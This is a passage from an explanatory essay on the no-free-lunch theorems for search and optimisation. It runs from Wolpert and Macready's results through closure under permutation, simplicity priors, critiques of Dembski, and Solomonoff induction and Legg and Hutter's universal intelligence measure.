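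The formula can also be read geometrically. Each list of numbers is an arrow in a space with one dimension for every function, and the uniform prior points along the diagonal. By Theorem 1, the arrows of all deterministic algorithms have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal (30 degrees in the example), so they lie on a cone around it. A prior that does not point along the diagonal makes a smaller angle with some of these arrows than with others, and the best algorithm for that prior is the one whose arrow makes the smallest angle with it.

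Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that the formula is hard to use in practice. Even for a familiar family such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, the prior *p* is difficult to write down, and deriving the best algorithm from *p* also appears difficult. They suggest that years of research have nevertheless produced algorithms well matched to this problem, without anybody stating *p*.

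Wolpert and Macready also average over all priors, as Wolpert did for learning, and find that the algorithms tie again. The same objection applies. The formula shows more directly why it is not enough to know that a problem has some structure, since a prior that favours candidate 3 does not help a method that never tries it.

### Problems that change during the search

Some problems change during the search, as when traffic alters the fastest delivery route. Wolpert and Macready model this with a rule *T* that turns the current function into another one before each evaluation after the first. The rule may differ from step to step, but it must never turn two different functions into the same one. Otherwise the functions could gradually narrow to a group on which some algorithms do better than others.

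Theorem 2 is that, for any starting function *f*₁ and any *m* greater than 1,

∑ P(*s* | *f*₁, *T*, *m*, *a*₁) = ∑ P(*s* | *f*₁, *T*, *m*, *a*₂),

where the sums run over all such rules and *s* leaves out the first score. The first score has to be left out because the starting function is fixed, so an algorithm may simply begin in a good place. After that, the current function turns into every possible function under equally many rules, and knowledge of the old function does not help with the new one. The result holds whether one uses the scores at the time of each evaluation or rescores all the candidates at the end.

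Some algorithms can do better than others on average when the rule of change is known, even if all starting functions count equally. Suppose the candidates form a ring, and every score moves one place to the right before each new evaluation. A method that also moves one place to the right gets the same score every time. If scores are 0 or 1, it finds a 1 on only half of the starting functions, however long it runs. A method that follows a 1 but switches to a different score after a 0 finds a 1 within two evaluations on three-quarters of them. Wolpert and Macready use methods of this kind to show that some algorithms are better than others under a particular pattern of change.

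### Wins, losses and margins

Equal averages do not imply that two methods beat each other equally often. Radcliffe and Surry show this with three methods, each of which tries three candidates in a fixed order. Lower scores are better, and the table shows how many evaluations each method needs to reach the lowest.

| Scores of candidates 1, 2 and 3 | Order 1-2-3 | Order 2-3-1 | Order 3-1-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
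| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The totals are equal, yet 2-3-1 beats 1-2-3 on three functions and loses on only two. Method 3-1-2 beats 2-3-1 by three to two, and 1-2-3 beats 3-1-2 by the same margin. Each method beats one of the other two and loses to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors.

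The wins balance when weighted by size. Whenever 2-3-1 beats 1-2-3, the margin is one evaluation, whereas 1-2-3 wins once by one and once by two. This is why Wolpert, looking back in 2020, wrote that a method loses to blind search on "as many" functions as it wins only if each result is weighted by its size.

Wolpert and Macready used the term "head-to-head minimax distinctions" for differences in the margins by which algorithms beat each other. One algorithm is superior to another in this sense if it wins by some margin on at least one function and the other never wins by that margin. By this test, 1-2-3 is superior to 2-3-1, although it wins less often. Someone who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind the alternative would have a reason to choose 1-2-3, even if all functions are weighted equally.

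Wolpert and Macready constructed their own example with three candidates and three scores. They also proved that no such difference can arise if the two algorithms never try the same candidate, as might happen with two hill climbers that start far apart. They did not know how common these differences are or how much they matter.

### Whether early success predicts later success

An obvious way to choose between two algorithms is to run both on the problem for a while and continue with the one that has found the better score. Wolpert and Macready compared this policy with its opposite, continuing with the one that has found the worse score. They showed that, for any fixed function, the two policies perform equally well when averaged over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced the two samples.

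An algorithm can be pictured as a table, with its early choices coming from the rows for short samples and its later choices from the rows for longer ones. If every way of filling in the table counts equally, the early rows carry no information about the later ones.

This result holds for every function, so it applies even if real problems are orderly. But it averages over all possible algorithms, which is no more realistic than averaging over all possible functions. Nearly all of those algorithms are tables with no pattern, which nobody could write down for any sizeable problem. The programs people run are short and usually apply the same rule early and late, so their early results may well be informative. Wolpert and Macready conclude that a sensible choice needs assumptions about the algorithms as well as the function, and they say these assumptions are poorly understood.

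### Starting from the problem

Wolpert and Macready advised starting from the problem, identifying its important features and then building an algorithm that uses them. They contrasted this with the practice, popular in some communities, of taking a particular algorithm and seeing how it performs on various functions. They warned that good results on a few test problems are a poor guide to results on others. Their examples of the right approach included the simplex algorithm, which is designed for linear programming (finding the best value of a linear formula within linear limits), and hand-built methods for the travelling salesman problem. General methods such as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms could not match those hand-built methods.

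Strauss and Balasubramanian write in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the theorems, that the warning still applies to much published work. They say many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they had got round the theorem.

Radcliffe and Surry agreed that an algorithm has to match its problem, and applied this to encodings as well. A genetic algorithm splices strings, so its performance depends on which string stands for which candidate. Their proof of the theorem keeps one function fixed and considers every possible encoding. For any two algorithms that never repeat themselves, and any encoding for the first, there is an encoding under which the second visits the same candidates in the same order. So over all encodings, the two algorithms carry out the same collection of searches. Radcliffe and Surry concluded that looking for a universal encoding is futile, as is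 looking for a universal algorithm.

Culberson gives the example of Gray codes, which rearrange strings of bits so that consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. Some researchers hoped that this would generally help genetic algorithms. Applying the rearrangement to a function repeatedly brings back the original function, after 32 steps for 30-bit strings. Applying the Gray code to all the functions in this loop moves each one to the next place, so it cannot change any algorithm's average over the loop.

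An encoding can still suit a particular family of problems. In earlier experiments on the travelling salesman problem, Radcliffe and Surry had compared four ways of encoding a tour. For each, they measured how much tour length varied among tours that shared parts of their encoding. Low variation suggests that the parts contribute to the length more or less independently, which a genetic algorithm can exploit. Most of the algorithms they tested did better with the low-variation encodings. This is fairly direct evidence that matching the encoding to the problem helps, though it comes from a single family of problems.

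Radcliffe and Surry also wanted researchers to change how they test algorithms. They proposed defining a class of problems, refining algorithms on a random selection from it, and comparing them only on other problems from the same class.

### Limits from complexity theory and lessons from evolution

Culberson likens black-box search to a scene in the film *UHF*, in which a blind man on a park bench twists a Rubik's cube at random and keeps asking his friend, "Is this it?" To prove the theorem, he imagines an adversary inside the black box who has no function in mind and makes up a random score whenever the algorithm tries a new string. The algorithm's choices have no effect on these scores, so no algorithm can do better than another. Making up the scores one at a time is equivalent to choosing a whole function at random at the start.

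The proof also shows how unusual the problems in the theorem are. To stay consistent, the adversary must be able to store a separate score for every string, and the number of strings doubles with each extra bit. Most problems people want to solve need far less memory. For example, a short program can calculate the length of any delivery route. Culberson asked whether the theorem would still hold if the adversary had only modest memory and computing time, and said he did not have an answer.

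For problems like these, Culberson thought that complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, implies much more severe limits. Consider graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points match. An algorithm that knows the whole network can work out the best colouring before submitting it, so it needs only one function evaluation, the minimum possible. Yet no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time if P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. That limit applies to a single, fully described kind of problem, whereas Theorem 1 concerns an average over all functions.

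Culberson expected adaptive methods to be most useful when a problem is only partly known. For instance, an algorithm might be built to colour networks but not be given the particular network. If the black box returns the colours as well as the score, the algorithm can infer that points of the same colour are not linked and keep those groups together when it builds new candidates.

Culberson thought genetic algorithms had no special claim to be universal optimisers. Much of the theory behind them rested on the schema theorem of John Holland, who pioneered the method. Roughly, the theorem is that bit patterns with above-average scores become more common in the next generation, if the effects of crossover and mutation are ignored. Culberson observed that an equally valid theorem holds for any other way of grouping the strings, so the schema theorem alone gives no reason to think that bit patterns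 are the right groups for a given problem. The user still has to find an encoding, breeding rules and settings that "make a poorly understood system solve a poorly understood problem".

Supporters of genetic algorithms could point to living things as evidence that the method works. Wolpert and Macready replied that we see only the current generation, and that nobody has run the alternatives for comparison. They wrote that, for all anyone knew, breeding from the least fit might have found better organisms in the long run. This follows if fitness is a patternless function, but that describes biology poorly, where offspring usually resemble their parents and the least fit may leave no offspring at all.

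Culberson explained more plausibly how evolution could succeed without being a universal method. Nature follows regular laws, and lineages whose DNA still worked after recombination were more likely to survive, so the way organisms mix their genes gradually came to suit the genes they had. He also questioned whether evolution optimises anything. A single flat leaf spread over the ground would collect sunlight with far fewer resources than a forest uses, but trees survive because they shade the leaf.

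## Which sets of problems the theorem covers, 1998 to 2010

Most people who use a search method care about only a small fraction of the *k*ⁿ possible objective functions, such as those in molecule design. In 2001 the computer scientists Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem, which identifies exactly which sets of functions are ones where all methods perform equally well on average.

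### Sets that contain every rearrangement

A set of functions is closed under permutation if rearranging any member's scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set. Under the sharpened theorem, all search methods perform equally well across a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. As in the original theorem, this assumes that methods never retry a candidate and that performance depends only on the scores seen.

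Suppose exactly one of four recipes is good. There are four such functions, one for each recipe that could be the good one, and moving the high score to a different recipe always produces another of the four. The set is therefore closed, and no method beats blind search on it. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, Igel and Toussaint (2004) give the average number of evaluations any method needs to find a good candidate as (*n* + 1)/(*g* + 1), where *g* of the *n* candidates are good. The average is 2.5 with one good recipe in four, 512.5 with one in 1,024, and about 93 with ten in 1,024.

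If only one recipe is good, each of these functions has a short description, because a program only has to specify that recipe. So every problem in a set can be simple without any method having an advantage.

Sets in which neighbouring candidates have similar scores are usually not closed. Suppose three candidates in a row have the scores 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and the goal is to find the 2 within two evaluations. One method starts at the left end. If the score there is 0, it tries the right end next, and otherwise it tries the middle. Another method starts in the middle and then tries the left end.

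| Scores from left to right | Do neighbours differ by at most 1? | Starting at the end | Starting in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | Yes | Succeeds | Fails |
| 2, 1, 0 | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 0, 2, 1 | No | Fails | Succeeds |
| 1, 0, 2 | No | Fails | Fails |
| 1, 2, 0 | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 2, 0, 1 | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |

All six functions form a closed set, and each method succeeds on four of them. The two smooth functions do not form a closed set, because rearranging their scores can put the 0 next to the 2. On those two, the method that starts at the end always succeeds, while the other succeeds half the time.

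Closure produces a tie because it makes no difference which candidate a method tries next. If a set consists of all the rearrangements of one function, the scores seen so far show which scores are left but not where they are, and every arrangement of the remaining scores is equally common. A larger closed set is several of these groups put together.

Suppose that a set contains a function *f* but lacks one of its rearrangements, *g*. Method A tries all the candidates in a fixed order. Method B uses a different fixed order, chosen so that it produces the same sequence of scores on *g* that A produces on *f*. A method earns one point for producing that sequence and nothing for any other. A earns its point on *f*, but B could earn one only on *g*, which is not in the set, so the two methods do not tie.

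### How rare closed sets are

Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. Rearranging a function never changes how many candidates have each score, and any two functions with the same tally of scores are rearrangements of each other. A closed set therefore includes either all the functions with a given tally or none of them. With *n* candidates and *k* scores, the number of possible tallies is

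*C* = (*n* + *k* − 1)! / (*n*! (*k* − 1)!),

so there are 2ᶜ − 1 closed sets, leaving out the empty one.

If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. One has no 1s, three have one, three have two, and one has three. These four possible counts of 1s give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty sets that are closed under permutation, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions. With eight candidates, there are 256 functions and nine possible counts, so only 511 of about 10⁷⁷ non-empty sets are closed.

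Igel and Toussaint conclude that a set of functions chosen at random will almost certainly not be closed under permutation. But nobody chooses problems at random, and Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that the rare closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice.

They answer that practical problems usually have neighbouring candidates and limits on how scores vary between neighbours. For example, two recipes might be neighbours if they differ in one decision, and a cook may be sure that no single decision turns the worst possible cookie into the best. Any function with at least two different scores can be rearranged to put a best candidate next to a worst one, so the set of functions that the cook thinks possible cannot be closed. A limit on the number of local minima (candidates that score lower than all their neighbours) also prevents the set from being closed, if the limit is below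 the largest number that a rearrangement could produce.

This is a better argument than the count, because it concerns something people often do know about their problems.

### When some functions are more likely than others

The sharpened theorem still weights every function in the set equally. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, gives a condition that covers any prior. Let *S* be any possible record of the candidates tried so far and their scores. All methods tie if and only if, for every such record, every score *y* and any two untried candidates *x* and *x*′,

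P(*f*(*x*) = *y* | *S*) = P(*f*(*x*′) = *y* | *S*).

In other words, what a method has seen must carry no information about which untried candidate is better.

Streeter's proof has two cases. If the equation fails for some record, two methods can behave identically until that record appears, after which one tries *x* and the other tries *x*′. They then have different chances of seeing *y*, so some performance measure distinguishes them. If the equation always holds, the choice of candidate never affects the chances of the next score, or therefore of the whole sequence of scores.

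Igel and Toussaint independently found an equivalent condition, which is that any two functions with the same tally of scores must be equally probable.

The condition allows a method to learn something about the untried candidates as a group. Suppose there is a one-half chance that a faulty oven ruins every recipe, and otherwise every recipe is good. The first recipe tried reveals the scores of all the others, yet all methods tie because no untried recipe is better than another. Toussaint later taught the theorem with a stronger condition, under which no score carries any information about any other. That condition is sufficient for a tie but not necessary, since the oven example violates it and all methods still tie.

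Streeter points out that if the condition held, two candidates in a genetic algorithm that share 98% of their genes would be no more likely to have similar scores than two that share 2%. Changing one gene at random would have the same expected effect on the score as replacing every gene.

Streeter also describes a bet. Someone samples 1,000 candidates that begin with one pattern of bits, which score 0.7 on average, and 1,000 that begin with another, which score 0.3 on average. The bettor must guess which group's next candidate will score higher. If the condition holds, the 2,000 scores don't help, and the difference between the groups is an extreme coincidence. Streeter argues that anyone who finds this unreasonable for their own problems has grounds for ignoring the theorem.

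### Functions that short programs can compute

Culberson had asked whether the theorem would still hold if the black box had only modest memory and computing time. Streeter answered the part about memory by arguing that practical objective functions are extremely compressible. If each candidate is 500 bytes long and each score takes 4 bytes, listing every score would take 2⁴⁰⁰⁵ bits, whereas the program that computes the scores in a real application might occupy tens of megabytes.

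Streeter proved that, for a very wide range of limits, the methods do not all tie on the set of functions whose description length is below the limit. The proof works by counting, which the 1,024 cookie recipes can illustrate. If the recipes are numbered from 0 to 1,023, a very short program can compute the function that passes the odd-numbered ones. This function passes exactly half the recipes, so it has 1,024!/(512! × 512!) rearrangements, or about 2¹⁰¹⁸·⁷.

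If the limit is 1,000 bits, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs fit within it, too few to compute all the rearrangements. The set of functions within the limit contains the odd-number function but lacks most of its rearrangements, so it is not closed. The same reasoning works for every limit from the length of the odd-number program up to 1,017 bits.

In Streeter's example, candidates are 32 bytes and scores are 1 byte, and the argument works for length limits up to 9.26 × 10⁷⁷ bits, or roughly one bit for every hundred atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store a function longer than that. Streeter also proved that search algorithms do not all perform equally well on average under priors that give simpler functions more weight.

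Even when every function in a set has a short description, all optimisers can still perform equally well on average. For example, the functions with one good recipe all have short descriptions, but they form a closed set, so the theorem applies to them. Streeter's result concerns the set of all functions below the limit on description length, which includes the odd-number function and many others.

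### What a broken tie is worth

Results like these show only that some method does better than some other on some performance measure. Streeter says that the 2003 proofs do not show that any method beats blind search, or that the measure is one that people would normally use. The measure in the proof of the sharpened theorem, which rewards one exact sequence of scores, is certainly not one that people would normally use. Even so, *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that many researchers took such results to mean that the theorem has little bearing on practice.

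The advantage may also be far too small to notice. Igel and Toussaint, for example, consider the set of all pass-or-fail functions on bit strings except those with the maximum number of local minima. For ten-decision recipes, this excludes only two functions, one that passes every recipe with an even number of yeses and one that passes every recipe with an odd number. Excluding them breaks closure. But all methods tie on the full set of 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, so without these two, any two methods' average success rates can differ by at most 2 in 2¹⁰²⁴ − 2, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

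A broken tie does not necessarily favour the methods that people like. If a set is not closed, the set of functions outside it is not closed either. In the table of six functions, starting at the end does better on the two smooth functions, while starting in the middle does better on the other four, by three successes to two. Someone who knew only that their set was not closed would have no reason to choose either method. Igel and Toussaint say that a broken condition makes a "Free Appetizer" possible rather than a free lunch, borrowing a joke from a 1999 paper by Droste, Jansen and Wegener.

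Proving that a particular method beats random search requires a more specific assumption. In 2001 Christensen and Oppacher analysed a simple method, the submedian-seeker, for problems where lower scores are better. It estimates the median score from a random sample. If a candidate scores below that median, the method tries the next one along. Otherwise it tries a random candidate. They proved that this method beats random search if nearby candidates have similar enough scores, in a particular sense.

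Suppose 100 candidates form a ring and the 50 good ones are all together. The candidate after a good one is then good in 49 cases out of 50, while a random jump lands on a good one about half the time. If good and bad candidates alternate around the ring, the next one is always bad, and the method does worse than random search. Even in the favourable case, the result concerns finding many better-than-median candidates, which is easier than finding the best one. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives another property that can make searching among neighbours better than blind search.

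Measuring every possible advantage directly is feasible only for tiny problems. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) goes through all 2²⁴ pass-or-fail functions on the 24 orderings of four items, and finds that some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others on certain subsets of these functions. Five items have 120 orderings, and therefore 2¹²⁰ such functions.

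### A hard problem next to every easy one

In 2002, Droste, Jansen and Wegener limited the optimistic reading with what they called an "almost" no-free-lunch theorem. Roughly, for any search method and any function, there are many almost identical and hardly more complex functions for which the method almost certainly fails to find the best candidate, even after a large number of evaluations.

An example with 30-bit strings shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose a method does very well on some function *f* and runs for 1,024 evaluations. There are about a billion strings, so at least one has no more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being tried. Now suppose we change *f* only by giving that string a new highest score. The method behaves exactly as it did on *f* until it tries that string, so it almost certainly misses the new best score. Describing the altered function takes little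 more than 30 bits beyond the description of *f*, because 30 bits are enough to name the string.

The altered version of *f* is simple if *f* is, so this does not depend on an average over patternless functions. Saying that real problems are simple is therefore not enough to show that a method will find the very best candidate on all of them.

This may still matter little in practice. On the altered function, the method finds the same good candidates as it did on *f* and misses only a peak that there was no sign of. Someone who wants a good cookie rather than the best possible one loses little. But a safe-cracker faces exactly this kind of function, because a combination that is almost right doesn't open the safe.

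### Training a champion

The results described so far keep the original assumption that performance depends only on the scores a method obtains. Wolpert and Macready dropped that assumption in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) and found that some methods then outperform others even when every function is weighted equally.

Their main example is self-play. A player trains on a limited number of games, choosing both its own moves and the opponent's replies. It then picks one move to use against a real opponent, who makes the reply that is worst for the player. Each training game scores one move against one reply, but the final result is the chosen move's lowest payoff over all replies, including those that never came up in training.

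Suppose there are two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1, which gives 16 payoff functions. In training, move 1 earned 1/2 against one reply, and move 2 earned 1 against one reply. Four of the 16 functions fit these results. The worst case for move 1 must be 1/2, because that is the lowest payoff and it has already occurred. The worst case for move 2 is 1/2 on two of the four functions and 1 on the other two. It averages 3/4, so choosing move 2 is better on average and never worse.

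This does not contradict the original theorem. When all payoff functions are weighted equally, the payoffs seen in training still carry no information about the unseen ones. But they do limit a move's worst-case payoff, which can be no higher than the lowest payoff seen for that move. One low payoff is therefore enough to show that the worst case is poor, although a high payoff doesn't show that it is good.

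How a player trains also affects its payoff. Wolpert and Macready compared two training plans for a game with equal numbers of moves, replies and training games. One tests every reply to a single move, and the other tests one reply to each move. With ten moves and payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average worst-case payoff of about 0.091 without training, 0.100 for one reply to each move, and 0.123 for every reply to a single move. All three payoffs are low because nearly every payoff function is patternless.

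The better choice keeps its advantage even when the opponent is not all-knowing. In the two-move game, Wolpert and Macready let the opponent know only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the payoffs, and move 2 remains better by an average of 1/4 in each case.

They add that the theorem still holds for the usual kind of coevolution in biology, where species adapt to one another but nobody trains a champion for a final contest. They assume that the combined state of the species never repeats exactly, which they consider a reasonable approximation.

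### Continuous ranges of candidates

Auger and Teytaud (2007), in *Continuous lunches are free!*, studied problems with infinitely many candidates. They argued that the theorem does not hold when candidates vary over a continuous range, such as recipes with any amount of sugar between 150 and 500 grams, so some methods do better than others. They proved that a weaker form of the theorem holds when the candidates can be listed one after another without end, like the whole numbers.

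In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014) thought Auger and Teytaud's theorem was correct but found a gap in its proof, where Auger and Teytaud had confused the randomness of the function with that of the search method. Alabert and colleagues also gave two cases in which all search methods do perform equally well on a continuous range. In one, the score at every point is an independent random draw, and in the other, a single random draw sets the score for all points.

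Auger and Teytaud had excluded the independent draws by requiring measurability, which means, roughly, that the candidates scoring above any given level must form a set with a well-defined total length. Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, calls this requirement artificial and points out that Rowe, Vose and Wright proved a version of the theorem in 2009 for any set of candidates, finite or infinite.

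Vose's explanation uses closure again. A function on the range from 0 to 1 might score every point in the lower half as a pass and every point in the upper half as a fail. Some subsets of the range are so scattered that they cannot be assigned a length. The points of such a subset can be matched one for one with the points of the lower half, and the remaining points with those of the upper half. Rearranging the scores to follow this matching produces a function that is not measurable. Therefore, a closed set of measurable functions can contain only functions that have the same score almost everywhere.

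Whether the theorem holds on a continuous range depends on which functions one counts. Alabert and colleagues consider the tied cases too odd to matter in practice. For instance, if the independent draws follow a bell curve, the function almost certainly has no minimum. Their result requires scores with finite variance and concerns ties on every performance measure. They leave open whether methods might tie more often on the one measure most users care about, the best score found.

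Measurability is a weak form of order. If the range is divided into a billion equal pieces and each piece gets its own random score, the resulting function is measurable, but a score in one piece carries no information about any other piece. A method can improve only by not trying the same piece twice. Useful methods need scores to be related over distances longer than one piece. Toussaint makes a similar point in his lecture slides, where he suggests that the theorem still applies to continuous ranges if one replaces "never repeats a candidate" with something like "never tries nearly the same candidate twice".

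### Natural selection as a test case

The best-known attempt to apply the theorem to the real world is in William Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. Dembski advocates intelligent design, the view that complex living things bear signs of an intelligent designer, and he used the theorem to argue that natural selection cannot have produced them.

Häggström, in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007), reconstructs Dembski's argument for a single species in a fixed environment. Each possible DNA sequence is a candidate. There are about 10^(1.8 billion) sequences up to the length of the human genome, and Häggström estimates that at most one in 10^1000 would produce a complex organism. He agrees that blind search would therefore need vastly longer than the age of the universe to find one. Dembski then used the theorem to argue that if no search method does better than blind search on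 average, natural selection cannot do better either, unless someone has matched the method to the fitness function or the fitness function to the method. He concluded that this match has to come from an intelligence.

In a reply preserved in the FRDB Archives, a collection of old forum posts, Wolpert called Dembski's arguments from the theorem "fatally informal and imprecise" and compared the book to something written in jello. He and the biologist Allen Orr also objected that evolution is more complicated than a search of one fixed function.

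The Panda's Thumb's *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011) describes how Eric Holloway, writing on an intelligent-design website, took that objection as an admission that the theorem does apply to simple models of evolution. Wolpert and Macready's statement that the theorem still holds for ordinary biological coevolution also weakens the objection, because if the theorem can cover many species adapting to one another, complexity alone does not exempt evolution from it.

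Häggström's reply does not depend on the complications, because it works for one species in a fixed environment. Under a uniform average, the fitness of every DNA sequence is an independent random draw, like the scores that Culberson's adversary makes up. If fitness worked like that, a healthy animal's genome with one letter changed would be no more likely to produce a healthy animal than a random sequence would.

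Similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. A human child typically has dozens of new mutations, and most children are healthy. A parent's fitness therefore provides a great deal of information about which untried sequences are worth trying. By Streeter's condition, search methods need not perform equally well on such a problem.

Dembski's use of the theorem therefore fails, but the fact that some search methods outperform others does not by itself show that mutation and selection can produce an eye. That depends on whether workable organisms are connected by small steps that selection can follow, which is a question for biology.

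Dembski also had a fallback argument, which he called the displacement problem. He argued that if natural selection succeeds because fitness is orderly, something has to explain the order. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had asked in 2000 where the "good" fitness landscapes came from, and Dembski returned to the subject in a 2005 draft. The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005) describes the draft as an assertion, with mathematics, that he had been right all along.

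The theorem does not help to explain where the order comes from, though that is a fair question. The uniform average does not give the probability that a universe will have one fitness function rather than another. Calling an orderly function improbable requires a separate argument that all of them were equally likely to become real. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to Wolpert's average over priors applies here too. In a 2005 preprint of his paper, Häggström adds that a designer would not solve the problem, since the designer's own complexity would also need explaining.

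## Priors that favour simple problems, 1964 to 2015

Streeter showed that search methods no longer perform equally well on average if simpler functions get more weight. This weighting came from a method of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which considers every possible program and favours the short ones. The method can learn to predict any sequence that a computer can generate, and later researchers built on it to define a general learner, a general optimiser and a general agent.

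### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the programs that produce it. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, the method now known as Solomonoff induction works as follows:

1. Start with every program that a general-purpose computer could run.
2. Give each program of *l* bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
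3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the symbols seen so far.
4. Predict each possible next symbol with a probability equal to its share of the remaining weight.
5. Observe the next symbol and return to step 3.

The weight of a program is the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. Each program has to mark its own end, so the weights add up to at most 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 13-bit program prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the method predicts a 0 with probability 8/9. If a 0 appears, the second program is ruled out. In reality, infinitely many longer programs would also fit, with very little weight each. The method keeps them all, so it combines Occam's razor (prefer the simpler explanation) with Epicurus's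 advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence.

The method makes few mistakes on any sequence that has a short program. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence. It starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and keeps it, because its output is always right. The total weight of all programs starts at 1 or less. Each time the method favours the wrong symbol, programs with at least half of the remaining weight drop out. The total can halve at most 100 times before it reaches 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the method makes at most 100 such mistakes, even if the sequence runs to billions of symbols.

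A finer measure takes account of how confident the method was. Let *e* be the shortfall at each step, meaning 1 minus the probability that the method gave to the correct symbol. Each step multiplies the remaining weight by 1 − *e*, and the product of all these factors can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Taking logarithms gives

∑ −ln(1 − *e*) ≤ 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69.

The shortfalls add up to at most 69, because −ln(1 − *e*) is at least *e*. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) state the general form of this bound, for any prior weight, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. The total squared error is at most about 35, however long the sequence, because −ln(1 − *e*) is also at least 2*e*². Programs can also describe chance processes, such as a biased coin, and a similar bound then holds for the expected error.

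Solomonoff's 1964 paper contained few rigorous results. The first error bound came 14 years later, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. It also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. If translating from one machine to another takes 1,000 bits, a program of 100 bits on the first may need 1,100 on the second, and the limit rises from 100 mistakes to 1,100. This increase hardly matters for a sequence of a billion symbols, but a limit of 1,100 mistakes guarantees nothing for a sequence of 1,000.

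### A score for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) extended Solomonoff's weights from predictors, which only observe, to agents, whose actions affect what they observe next. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses the number of heads, earning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. A more capable agent would keep count of the results in case the coins are biased.

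The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = ∑ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and *K*(μ) is the environment's description length.

"Universal" therefore means that every computable environment has some weight, but simple ones have much more. An environment whose description is 10 bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of the weight. The no-free-lunch theorems instead use a uniform average. Legg and Hutter point out that a uniform average is impossible here, because equal weights on infinitely many environments could not add up to 1.

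The score also differs from broad competence because it weights problems by program length, not by how often they arise in the real world. A kitchen would take a very long program to describe, so learning to cook adds almost nothing to the score by itself. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well people would score, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. They suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might compare well with people.

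Specialised systems score badly on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure. IBM's Deep Blue excelled at chess, but that is one fairly complex environment and the machine could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner would outscore it. This learner keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one, which earns some reward in a great many simple environments. Nobody has measured these scores, since description length is incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

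AIXI, an agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. At each step, it gives Solomonoff-style weights to all the environments that fit its history, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Its top score is weak evidence that AIXI is the ideal of intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from AIXI's equations.

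Even an ideal agent can fail in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins the note by saying "yes" and loses it by saying "no". After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say "yes", but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer, and they designed their measure to reward Occam's razor on average.

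*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for these weights.

### How large the free lunch is

If simple problems are more likely, some methods do better than others on average. The size of this advantage differs greatly between learning and optimisation.

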